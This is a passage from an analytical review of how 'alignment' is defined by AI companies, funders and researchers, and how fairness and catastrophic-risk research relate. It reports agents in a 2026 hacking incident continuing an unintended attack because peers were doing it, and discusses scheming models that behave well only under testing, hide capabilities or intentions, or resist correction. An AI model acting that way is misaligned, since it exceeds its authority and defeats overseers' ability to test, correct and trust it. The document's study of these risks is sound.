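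Dai pointed out that it is easier to choose values for a useful chatbot than values that would somehow prevent a catastrophe. It is also easier to average people's judgements than to deal with their disagreements. She thought preference training taught a chatbot to sound good without changing what lay underneath. To test this, she asked ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. ChatGPT called her Mei Ling, Claude called her Mei Chen, and both described her as shy, studious and diligent. Two answers prove little, but they are consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had measured in 2022.

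She found the same weakness in Anthropic's constitution, the written principles that an AI model uses to compare answers during Claude's training. One principle in the version she quoted favours the answer that "implies that the AI system only has desires for the good of humanity". A system with other goals could satisfy this principle by lying. Her objection therefore matters at least as much for catastrophic risk, where people fear deceptive alignment, as for fairness.

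The companies had already answered this kind of criticism. Ouyang and colleagues argued that work on real products quickly shows which methods fail, whereas earlier alignment research had been rather abstract. They acknowledged that they weren't facing the problems that only superhuman systems would pose, but several proposals for aligning such systems include preference training. Anthropic noted that people in AI safety often debated whether preference training was "really" safety research, and maintained that it was. The company's later work, including the constitution and automated searches for a model's faults, would have been impossible without preference training. Anthropic added that if alignment makes models more valuable, developers have a reason to invest in it.

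Who is right depends largely on whether aligning chatbots is similar to aligning much stronger systems. If it is, the methods that OpenAI tested on paying customers will need to be improved but not replaced. In 2022 OpenAI expected a fairly continuous transition to stronger systems, but conceded that if there were a sharp break, most of the lessons from InstructGPT would be of little direct use. By July 2023 it had written that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". That is compatible with the companies' answer, which requires only that the techniques be a useful first step, but it is harder to reconcile with calling a chatbot aligned and letting readers suppose that the larger problem is nearly solved.

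In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) mainly criticize the gap between the public and technical meanings of "alignment". They write that the word suggests moral harmony between machines and people to the public, while engineers usually measure it with narrow proxies such as a reward model's score. A developer can therefore benefit from the broad meaning and retreat to the narrow one when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues call this strategic polysemy. Their definition doesn't require intent to deceive, only that the effect is foreseeable and that institutions reward it.

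The charge fits some documents better than others. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues spent a whole section explaining that their model reflected the preferences of a few dozen contractors, the researchers and some customers. In its post about ChatGPT a year later, OpenAI wrote about "human values" while describing much the same process. Nothing in the post is false, but someone who read only the post would have a much grander idea of what the raters had achieved. The broad usage also carried a risk for the researchers. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, worried that people who disliked inoffensive chatbots would turn against alignment as a whole.

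### Unauthorised behaviour in 2026

Now that companies sell agents, misalignment can describe something a system does on its own initiative. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, reports that OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, use the word for unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour, whether or not it causes harm. METR applied it to a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had recognised that no one intended the attack, but one wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it", and concluded that they should continue.

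Under Anthropic's 2021 definition, a racist answer is misaligned because it harms someone. Under the newer definition, misalignment depends on whether the system departed from what people wanted it to do, not on whether it caused harm. The hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness would count as aligned, because it predicted what its developers had chosen, while a chatbot that insulted a patient against its developer's rules would count as misaligned. Whether bias counts as misalignment then depends on what the company has forbidden, so a company with weak rules about discrimination would have fewer failures to report.

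Another difficulty, according to Großmann, is that nobody can observe an intention directly. If a company's hiring assistant ranks women lower, the company can say afterwards that it never intended this, and almost any harm can be called "misalignment" in the same way. He proposes setting the standard in advance, much as a court judges negligence by what someone could have known at the time. The company might, for example, publish before launch how much the assistant's rankings of equally qualified men and women may differ. Setting that limit would still require a judgement about what counts as bias, as removing gender stereotypes from word associations did.

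AI companies also still use "alignment" to describe individual systems. Großmann quotes Anthropic as observing in 2026 that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence or from "alignment at the individual level". In this usage, a thousand agents can each be aligned and still behave badly as a group. Sociotechnical alignment is much broader, covering the institutions and people around a system as well as the software.

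Company usage widened from 2021 to early 2023, and OpenAI's has since moved partly back towards control. "Superalignment" gave control a name separate from bias, and the definition Großmann reports focuses on agents that exceed their authority. However, "unintended" can still cover a biased answer as easily as "implicit intention" did in 2022. It would also be rash to infer too much from definitions used to classify incidents, because a chatbot that writes slightly colder references for women may never produce an identifiable incident, whereas an agent that breaks into another company's computers produces one with a date and a log.

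## What have funders paid for under the name of alignment?

A funder that invites applications has to describe beforehand what it will pay for, while a company can change what it means by "alignment" from one document to the next. Between 2015 and 2026, funders who used the word generally wanted research on controlling very capable systems, and those who wanted research on fairness asked for it under other names.

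Calls for proposals are good evidence of what a funder intended to support, but they don't show what successful applicants did. Funders usually welcome ideas beyond the topics they list, so a call that doesn't mention fairness may still be open to it.

### Two summaries out of 37

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition began with $10 million from Elon Musk, who had seen how many AI researchers signed the institute's open letter on research priorities. *Request for proposals* (Hibbard 2015) is the institute's announcement, as forwarded to a mailing list by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. It offered $6 million for research on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" rather than more capable, and it contains neither the word "alignment" nor the word "fairness". Work on near-term problems could get priority only if its solutions were likely to be important first steps towards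 long-term solutions, so someone who wanted to study biased loan software would have had to explain how this would help with far more capable machines.

That summer the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total at $6.5 million. Bostrom's proposed policy centre, which would study the long-term impacts of AI, was to receive $1.5 million.

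Only two of the 37 project summaries contain the word "alignment". Benja Fallenstein of MIRI proposed simple models of machines that don't resist their programmers' corrections. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, proposed a workshop to teach 45 promising AI students the thinking skills "most relevant to AI alignment". Her summary discusses biases, by which she meant errors in human reasoning. Two more summaries, by Russell and by Francesca Rossi (then president of an international AI conference), use "align" or "aligned" about the values of machines.

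None of the 37 projects is about discrimination. The closest is Vincent Conitzer's plan for software that makes moral judgements, which he hoped would also help people avoid mistakes such as partiality. The institute chose projects on topics beyond superintelligence, including legal liability for robots, autonomous weapons, and trading software that might destabilise financial markets. It could have supported one on biased software too, but the summaries don't show whether anyone proposed one.

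Some of the methods could have helped with fairness anyway. Brian Ziebart wanted to stop software from being overconfident about data unlike its training data, and planned to weight some mistakes more heavily than others. Russell later recommended much the same for the software that mislabelled Jacky Alciné's photos. Ziebart's summary doesn't mention that kind of harm.

Long Ouyang proposed software that would work out what users meant as well as what they literally said. A program asked for a word that starts with "a" might return just "a", which is truthful but unhelpful. Christiano also won a grant, for a system that would act as its human operator would have acted. Seven years later, both men were among the co-authors of the InstructGPT paper, with Ouyang listed first, and it counted avoiding bias among a user's implicit intentions. This would have been hard to predict from their project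 summaries, so a funder's description of a project is not a reliable record of where the research led.

### When funders defined the word

In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered about $120,000 to independent researchers, at roughly $10,000 a month. He defined AI alignment as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". Work on fairer hospital software could have qualified, since patients have an interest in fair treatment. His definition the following year was narrower, covering only what a machine is trying to do.

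But Christiano restricted the money to existential risk from AI's "irreversible unintended effects on society's trajectory" and excluded short-term problems. He was concerned with mistakes that a whole society could never correct, whereas the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm could change what the algorithm predicted, although too late to help a patient who had already missed out on care. One person with a small budget decided the terms of this funding call, and he told applicants that his process would not be accountable to anyone else. The call is still useful evidence of a funder defining alignment broadly and then paying for only part of what the definition covered.

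The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre, has used value alignment in a similar way. Its Value Alignment Project seeks to prevent AI systems from "inadvertently acting in ways inimical to human values", which could easily include discrimination. But its examples are about control. Researchers at Oxford studied learning systems that don't resist interruption, and others that incur a penalty when they observe their own rewards.

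The Future of Life Institute's next competition was similar. Its *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017) drew many topics from *Concrete Problems*, which had set fairness aside, and from MIRI's research agenda. One topic was how a machine could learn what people want when human feedback is slow and scarce. But the competition's wider aims left room for other work, since the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* cites a principle that calls for research on economics, law, ethics and social studies as well as computer science.

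Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that had also contributed to the 2015 programme, defined alignment more narrowly. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million per project for work on AI systems that surpass their designers in ability and still "robustly try to do what their designers intended". This combines MIRI's restriction to very capable machines with Christiano's emphasis on trying. In 2025, its *A Call for AI Safety Research* described the risk that misaligned systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people. The hospital software wouldn't count under this description either, since people had given it the goal of predicting costs.

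In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on aligning superhuman systems, rather than existing ones such as OpenAI's own chatbots. OpenAI ran the program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It wrote that it already aligned its existing systems with preference training, but that this might not be sufficient for superhuman ones.

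OpenAI's suggested topics included honesty, ways to inspect a model's inner workings, and weak-to-strong generalization, which is about whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker supervisor. Honesty was also one of Anthropic's three criteria for an aligned assistant, but OpenAI didn't list fairness, which Anthropic had included under harmlessness. OpenAI said that its list was incomplete and that applicants needed no experience in alignment, so a fairness researcher could have applied, but only with a project about machines much smarter than people.

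### Two programmes at one American agency

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the academic research in the United States, supported both fairness and safety without calling either one alignment. Its *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2019) set aside $7.6 million for six to nine projects "driven by fairness considerations". NSF and Amazon had each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. They repeated the call under the same title, most recently in 2021.

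In 2019, NSF suggested topics that went well beyond removing biased data. It invited proofs that certain definitions of fairness are mutually inconsistent, the kind of result Chouldechova had used to explain the dispute over COMPAS. It also wanted methods for detecting bias in systems already in use, and algorithms that adjust quickly to differences between groups of people. Every project needed a leader with expertise in computer science, but NSF also expected ideas from fields such as psychology.

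In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) turned to safety with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which offered $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. NSF asked for rigorous evidence that a system would behave safely even in conditions its developers had not tested. The failures it wanted to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes what many people call misalignment. The first awards totaled $10.9 million, according to NSF's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*.

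NSF mentioned criminal justice among the areas where safety mattered. Its list of safety properties included robustness and resilience to rare, extreme events, but not fairness. The list was open-ended, so an applicant could have argued that a parole score is unsafe unless its false positive rates stay within a stated limit for every group. That requirement is precise enough to test, but NSF did not suggest any such project.

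NSF's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems took part in both programmes, working with the agency's social scientists on fairness and with two other computing divisions on safety. The technical problems sometimes overlapped. A researcher who wanted to improve speech recognisers that fail on unfamiliar accents could have applied to either programme, but with a different emphasis for each. Safety proposals that mainly improved ordinary accuracy were out of scope, so for that programme the researcher might have needed to concentrate on making the software detect when it was likely to be wrong.

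### Two programmes in Britain

Britain divided its grants differently. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute) launched a programme on "systemic AI safety". The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* presented it as a way to broaden the institute's work beyond testing models. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) defined the aim as protecting societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of using AI, and limited funding to £200,000 per project. The first phase had £4 million for around 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

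Some of those risks concerned fairness. In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), the institute worried that AI assistants for police call handlers could reinforce "societal biases" or send emergency services to the wrong places. It also asked whether biased transport systems might affect urban planning and people's access to services. These questions resemble what Alondra Nelson calls thick alignment, but the institute didn't use the word "alignment" for them.

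Applicants couldn't propose to repair the models themselves. The institute gave the example of misinformation, where helping people to recognise trustworthy material was in scope but training a model to be more factual was not. By the same reasoning, an applicant could study how call handlers might notice a biased recommendation, but not how to retrain the software that made it. This restriction is awkward for fairness research, because with the hospital algorithm, doctors' oversight corrected little of the bias and a new prediction target corrected most of it.

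A year later, the renamed AI Security Institute began a much larger programme for work on models. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* announced £15 million for research on risks from misaligned systems. Digital Watch's *Alignment Project to tackle safety risks of advanced AI systems* quotes Peter Kyle, the responsible minister, who described alignment very broadly as getting systems to do what people want, so that they always act "in our best interests". A biased hiring tool would fail that test because it would not act in the best interests of the applicants it wrongly rejected.

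The AI Security Institute's funding had a narrower purpose. In *Our priority research areas*, the institute required each project to address either how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten "our collective security", even if the systems attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Neither question covers bias in parole scores, though the institute encouraged anyone unsure about the scope to apply.

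In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* named the winners from more than 800 applications across 42 countries. It defined alignment research as work on AI that does what people intend, "avoids harmful side effects" and stays under human control. Discrimination could be a harmful side effect, but none of the three projects the institute chose as examples was about it. The first is a system that checks its own hypotheses and has as little capacity as possible to pursue goals. In the second, economists are designing rules and incentives for AI systems, and in the third, physicists and computer scientists are trying to make the results of training more predictable. Some of the other 57 projects may well deal with bias.

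Companies had more say in the Alignment Project than in the American fairness programme. Amazon helped pay for NSF's grants but had no role in choosing the projects. In the Alignment Project, each funder could score applications by its own criteria, and the original funders included Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Companies could therefore help decide which alignment research to fund, as well as how to define alignment in their own products, though this doesn't show that any company influenced an award. OpenAI joined with £5.6 million when the winners were announced, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

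By then the total had grown to £27 million, and the government promised a second round that summer. Later, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reported that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

### Did any funder combine the two?

| Year | Funder | Sum | Does the call use "alignment"? | How the funder defined it | Is fairness in scope? |
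|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $6 million offered, about $7 million awarded | No | – | Not mentioned |
| 2017 | Christiano | About $120,000 | Yes | Building AI that robustly advances human interests | Not as a short-term problem |
| 2019 | National Science Foundation and Amazon | $7.6 million | No | – | Yes, it is the whole subject |
| 2023 | National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | $20 million | No | – | Not mentioned |
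| 2023 | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Yes | Steering and trusting AI much smarter than people | Not listed |
| 2024 | AI Safety Institute | £8.5 million | No | – | Yes, in society but not in models |
| 2025 | AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million, later £27 million | Yes | Making powerful AI reliably act as people intend | Not listed |

No call from these funders both used the word "alignment" and listed fairness as a topic. Academics and AI companies were already using the word for both concerns by 2022, but this broader use did not lead to a shared budget.

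The British systemic programme came closest to combining fairness and catastrophic risk. It covered biased public services as well as AI agents that collude or modify themselves. One suggested project would study how insurers could better price both "ongoing harms that impact specific communities" and rare but enormous catastrophes. But the institute was less interested in highly advanced systems that might take more than five years to develop, so it left out some of the scenarios that most worry the AI safety community.

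UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, also brought the two concerns together in a call on responsible AI. The call listed bias, labour rights and social justice among the issues, discussed "dimensions of AI safety", and sought better ways to check that systems are "safe, ethical, and beneficial". UKRI also helps fund the Alignment Project, so it has supported work on both concerns without needing one name for them.

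The word "alignment" is also an unreliable guide to the amount of funding. Anyone who searched only for it would miss NSF's $20 million safety programme, even though Open Philanthropy supported the programme and one of its aims was to prevent systems from pursuing unintended objectives.

Funders have practical reasons to keep budgets separate. Reviewers have to rank the applications, and an audit of a police dispatch system is hard to compare with a mathematical proof about superhuman machines. A broad call can also attract more applications than reviewers can read closely. The AI Safety Institute expected so many for its systemic programme that it reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random.

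## Has the shared word brought the two kinds of research together?

Researchers can write a paper together without a joint grant, so separate budgets need not have kept the two communities apart. A large study that Roytburg and Miller published in December 2025 found that most collaboration stays within one community or the other. That conclusion holds up, but the gap between the communities is narrower than the headline figures suggest, and the study can't show whether the word "alignment" affected it.

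### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, but FAccT and AIES are also included. They searched for relevant papers using 114 safety keywords, such as "corrigibility" and "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact" and "predictive policing". Keywords alone matched far too many irrelevant papers, so they then used a language model to check titles and abstracts and discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

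Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to sort papers into camps. They counted 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords, and 609 that matched some of each, which they called mixed. They sorted authors in the same way, by combining the scores of each person's papers. To study collaboration, they kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, because the network of all authors was too sparse.

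In this network, 83.1 percent of the links between co-authors joined two people from the same camp. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, about half the links would have. The researchers shuffled the camp labels at random many times and almost never got a result as high as 83.1 percent.

Roytburg and Miller then measured the distance between researchers through co-authorship. Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, a co-author's co-author is two steps away, and so on. Only 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 percent expected with shuffled labels.

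### How wide is the gap?

In the network, 51 percent of authors were mixed, but this is weak evidence of a large middle group because it was easy to qualify. An author with nine pure safety papers and a tenth that matched one keyword from each list counted as mixed. The safety list also includes words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper could match a safety keyword without discussing safety.

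The 83.1 percent figure does not seem to count these mixed authors as a separate group. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent went to another safety researcher, which means 277 links within safety for every 100 between the camps. For ethics, the share was 68.2 percent, which adds 214 links within ethics for the same 100. In total, 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 percent, were within a camp. Since this calculation gives the exact figure without any links to mixed authors, Roytburg and Miller probably either left those authors out or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the figure describes collaboration among the half of the researchers who were least likely to cross between the camps.

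The full table of distances is also less stark than the comparison between 16.9 and 21.5 percent.

| Maximum distance | Safety–safety pairs connected | Ethics–ethics pairs connected | Safety–ethics pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, ethics researchers were less well connected to one another than to safety researchers. On average, 19.3 percent of pairs inside a camp were connected at that distance, also below the 21.5 percent expected from shuffled labels, so the boundary between the camps can't explain all of the shortfall in connections across it. Part of the shortfall probably arises because people who publish a lot are more likely to be mixed and also have more co-authors, which makes everyone else look isolated by comparison. The gap between cross-camp pairs and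 pairs inside a camp is 2.4 percentage points at five steps and is no longer statistically significant by seven.

Roytburg and Miller also describe contact between the camps as fragile because it depends on a few people. They found that 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the camps ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. But the figure was still 86.4 percent when the camp labels were shuffled. Most academic networks depend on a few very prolific people, and safety and ethics do so only slightly more than usual.

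Some separation is normal even between neighbouring fields. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) traces citations among papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision. Researchers in each field cited their own field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have by picking papers at random. Because citations and co-authorship are different measures, these numbers can't be used to judge whether safety and ethics are further apart than, say, language and vision. They do suggest that fields can be divided without a quarrel or a confusing word causing it.

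### On which side did "alignment" count?

In their introduction, Roytburg and Miller use "alignment" for the whole subject and describe safety and ethics as two tracks within it. But their safety keywords include "AI alignment research", "goal misalignment" and "value misalignment", while their ethics keywords include no equivalent. Their instructions to the language model also put "value alignment" under safety.

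Suppose a researcher who studies biased hiring software starts calling the bias a form of value misalignment. Her paper now matches a keyword from each list and counts as mixed, though she is doing the same work with the same colleagues. If many researchers did this, the two literatures would appear to be merging even though only their vocabulary had changed. The study also combines six years of data into one network, so it can't show whether the two camps moved closer together as more people used the word for both concerns.

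For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) searched 37,260 abstracts from language-processing conferences and journals for words such as "alignment", "moral" and "preferences". After several rounds of filtering and reading, they kept 281 papers about making text-based AI behave in socially desirable ways. They then used software to group these papers by the words in their abstracts. Preference training accounted for 75 papers, bias and stereotypes for 45, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, for 32. The rest covered topics such as personalisation, moral beliefs and cultural differences.

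So in language processing, at least, work on bias and safety appears in one literature under one heading. But "safety" in these 32 papers mostly means refusing harmful requests, which is very different from preventing a takeover. The software also put each paper in a single group, so the counts can't show how many papers dealt with both bias and jailbreaks.

The annotators who read the abstracts also wrote down what the system in each paper was meant to be aligned with. Their most common answer was "underspecified", meaning that the abstract didn't make it clear. They reported that authors used "values", "safety" and "fairness" quite differently. Some of the papers may have been clearer beyond the abstract, but Dönmez and Falenska found the same vagueness when they read a selection more closely. Two researchers can easily cite each other's work on "alignment with human values" without noticing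 that they are working on different problems.

### Do the senses compete?

Jha and colleagues think that clearer language would reveal a real conflict between their three senses of alignment (reliability at tasks, good effects on society and avoiding a takeover), because a change that helps with one can set back another. Grietzer (2024) gave an earlier version of the idea in *the problem with the word alignment*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit. Grietzer drew on internal writings by Jha and complained that the vocabulary of alignment creates "bias and confusion".

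Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up. People who worry about misinformation want less of it. But a model that makes fewer mistakes about the world may also be more accurate about its own situation, including whether somebody is testing it. If such a model were scheming, or secretly working against its overseers, it could use that accuracy to behave well only during tests or to hide its capabilities. Someone whose main fear is a takeover might therefore object to a more accurate chatbot unless its developers also took specific countermeasures.

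Jha and colleagues' second example is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Developers may train a model to keep this text inoffensive. Users then see nothing objectionable, but the model may have learned to hide its intentions. A third example is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. A chatbot that corrects a conspiracy theorist does some good, but it also gives the company that runs it more power over what people believe, which matters to anyone who fears that humans will gradually lose influence.

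These examples show that the aims can conflict, but not how often they do. The authors accept this and propose measuring how far methods that reduce hallucination also improve the abilities a scheming model would need. Großmann later cited their paper as having shown that improving one kind of alignment can worsen another, which overstates what an argument from examples can establish. How much the aims conflict may also depend on the method. Teaching a chatbot to admit that it doesn't know something might do less to help it scheme than giving it a better picture of the world.

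The hallucination example is also more about competence than fairness. Nearly any improvement in a general-purpose model could help it scheme, whether or not it makes the model fairer. Many fairness repairs don't carry this risk. For example, the change that made the hospital software fairer did not make it better at deceiving people. The two senses of alignment may conflict in large general models but hardly at all in software that scores patients or prisoners, where much of the research on algorithmic fairness began.

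Jha and colleagues argue that the disagreement can't be purely about values, since almost nobody wants an AI takeover. They conclude that people who give the danger low priority must find it implausible. Many critics do, but someone can also take the danger seriously and still think harm to people today should come first. Either way, the two sides disagree about how plausible the danger is or which harms should come first, not about the definition of alignment.

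The two research teams also draw opposite practical conclusions. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks and mixed panels of reviewers. Jha and colleagues consider plans for unification premature and recommend a separate group of reviewers for each kind of alignment. They cite the network study as evidence that expertise is already divided, but they describe it as a study of citations when it measured co-authorship. The mistake matters because Roytburg and Miller warn that people who never write together may still read and use each other's work. Separate reviewers would probably judge technical details better, but authors would have one less reason to make their work understandable to the other camp.

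### Methods that could serve both

Even Jha and colleagues accept that some methods are useful for either sense of alignment. One is filtering training data. A developer could remove racist abuse so that a model is less likely to imitate it, and could use similar software to remove descriptions of how to fool a safety test. Both kinds of filtering may only slightly reduce the model's general ability. Someone still has to decide separately what counts as abuse and what counts as dangerous knowledge, so what the two kinds of filtering share is mostly engineering.

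Outside evaluation is also useful to both kinds of research, because a company has reasons to overlook its own product's faults, whether a bias against women or an ability to copy itself to other computers. But a test for one fault reveals nothing about the other. Jha and colleagues warn that an official who orders an "alignment" audit without saying which kind could get a careful report on the wrong danger.

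Roytburg and Miller see more room for exchange. Safety researchers have developed mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model to produce a given output. An auditor might use the same tools to check whether hiring software infers applicants' sex from their CVs and uses it to rank them. Ethics researchers, in turn, know how to involve affected people in designing a system, and safety researchers who want to align a machine with "human values" need a way to find out what those values are.

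Roytburg and Miller also propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist jailbreaks and to treat different groups fairly. A developer could pass the first half by making the model refuse anything slightly suspicious. But if the model then refused harmless requests more often when people wrote in a particular dialect, it would fail the second half. Combining the tests is a good idea because it would reveal a conflict that two separate tests would miss. So far the benchmark is only a proposal, as is most of the exchange of methods they recommend.

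*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also supports the case for common ground. The paper argues against treating AI safety as research on human extinction, partly because this excludes people who work on safety for other reasons, and partly because anyone who doubts the extinction scenario may then resist safety measures in general. To find out what safety researchers study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following references from 11 influential works, screened the results, and kept 383.

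Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers software that fails when its data is messy or unusual. A lack of monitoring was second, and includes research on systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes both the theory of machines that resist correction and the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, such as that done for aircraft, and that it should welcome people with many motives.

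Their search terms made this result likely. Engineers have long used "robust" for software that copes with bad data, so a search for the word will find a lot of work on such software. The review also leaves out the AI Alignment Forum, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this is a serious omission. They have shown that many people do safety research without thinking about extinction, but that doesn't mean extinction is a minor concern among those who call their work alignment.

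The review is even weaker evidence of common ground with fairness. None of its eight risks is bias or discrimination, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention bias in their discussion. They also excluded papers whose lessons apply only to one narrow field, which might well have ruled out the study of the hospital algorithm. "Everyone" in the title mostly means engineers of different kinds. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want people to share the word "safety", with alignment as one topic among many.

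### An empty word or a convenient one?

Two groups of scholars have tried to explain how so many people can use "alignment" without agreeing on what it means. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that different groups can fill with their own aims and rally around. Few people object to AI that is "aligned with human values", because the phrase doesn't yet commit anyone to anything. Kirk and colleagues found researchers using "alignment" to mean agreement with people's standards, wants, motives, intentions, expectations or goals, and sometimes to mean preventing the end of the world.

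In their view, the word can stay empty only until a developer has to train a model and write instructions for raters. The developer must then decide whether to ask about something broad, such as which of two answers is better, or something specific, such as which is less offensive. The developer must also decide whether to define that quality in detail or let raters interpret it.

The second choice is especially important for fairness. Suppose ten people rate a joke about wheelchair users, and the two who use wheelchairs find it offensive and the other eight don't. If the developer wants everyone to apply a detailed written definition in the same way, the two dissenting answers count as errors, and a majority vote removes them. If the developer wants to know how different people react, those two answers may be the most useful ones. Kirk and colleagues don't think one approach is always right,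 because a company enforcing a policy needs consistent ratings, while a researcher studying disagreement needs to see where people differ. They ask only that developers choose an approach in advance and state which one they chose.

This would help a fairness researcher judge whether someone else's "alignment data" is useful to her. It would help takeover research less, because a scheming model would show raters what they wanted to see.

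LaCroix and colleagues reject the comparison with an empty signifier. They accuse AI developers of strategic polysemy, which requires "alignment" to have at least two definite meanings, so that a speaker can retreat from the grand one to the technical one. They call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". They also point out that when an older AI program did something its developers hadn't intended, people called it a bug. Calling the program "misaligned" makes the same failure sound like a philosophical problem.

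Strategic polysemy describes the word's history better than emptiness does, because Russell, MIRI and Christiano each meant something fairly precise, though not the same thing. Emptiness better describes sentences about "human values" at the start of a paper that never mentions them again. Careful definitions would fix the emptiness, but they wouldn't stop glosslighting, which depends on having a careful definition to fall back on. To stop glosslighting, conferences, investors and journalists would have to stop rewarding the grander meaning.

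Neither paper measures how the word affects collaboration. LaCroix and colleagues quote another scholar's view that such terms are harmless among specialists and cause trouble once outsiders hear them. That view is too optimistic, because the vague abstracts Dönmez and Falenska found were written by specialists for other specialists. But if Laclau's idea applied fully, the word should also have rallied the two communities to a common cause, and the co-authorship figures show little sign of this in research.

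### What conferences, training and money did

Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to separate conferences, funding and university departments. They didn't measure the effect of any of these, but each could keep people apart even if everyone agreed on what "alignment" meant. A mathematician who proves theorems about shutdown buttons and a sociologist who interviews prisoners about parole scores have different skills and usually different employers, and each needs publications that their own department will recognise. Safety researchers typically test a model by trying to provoke a failure, while ethics researchers more often audit a system where people use it. Engineers who sympathise with a call for justice may still not know how to put it into a training procedure.

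People trying to bring the two communities together have mostly used names other than "alignment". NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), a workshop at one of the largest machine learning conferences, listed collaboration between the two communities among its goals. The organisers held it again the following year at a conference on language models. COLM's *Third Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) 2025* (2025) asked for work on fairness, accountability and safety together. At Stanford, researchers from both sides met under the name "sociotechnical AI safety". MINT Lab's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* reports "fruitful discussions" there, though the lab was one of the hosts and had reason to describe the event favourably.

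Money may explain why that meeting was about "safety". Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, another of the hosts, noted that AI companies and governments had promised a "glut" of funding for the field. Researchers who study present harms therefore have a reason to ask what AI safety includes. They had less reason to ask what alignment includes when funders kept separate budgets for fairness and alignment.

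The word itself could still have had an effect. Detecting it would require comparing fairness researchers who adopted "alignment" with colleagues at the same conferences who didn't, to see which group later wrote more papers with safety researchers. The studies of co-authorship and vocabulary don't make that comparison.

The most promising case of the word connecting the two fields is *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems*, a 2026 workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Its organisers argue that ideas of fairness developed for software that makes predictions are no longer enough for chatbots and agents, and they want to study fairness throughout the process of aligning a model. "Alignment" here refers largely to techniques such as preference training, which fairness researchers and the people who train chatbots can both study. But preference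 training had left measured bias roughly unchanged in 2022, so fairness researchers would have had good reason to study it whatever it was called.

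## Has the shared word helped or hurt political coalitions?

Political cooperation may be easier than joint research, because people can sign the same letter or support the same law without sharing methods or reasons. Since at least 2019, writers on AI have argued about whether the ethics and safety communities should approach governments together. Some think both would gain influence. Others fear that combining the two would harm work on control or on justice. Events since 2023 lend some support to each view, but the word "alignment" played little part in those events.

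### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on why

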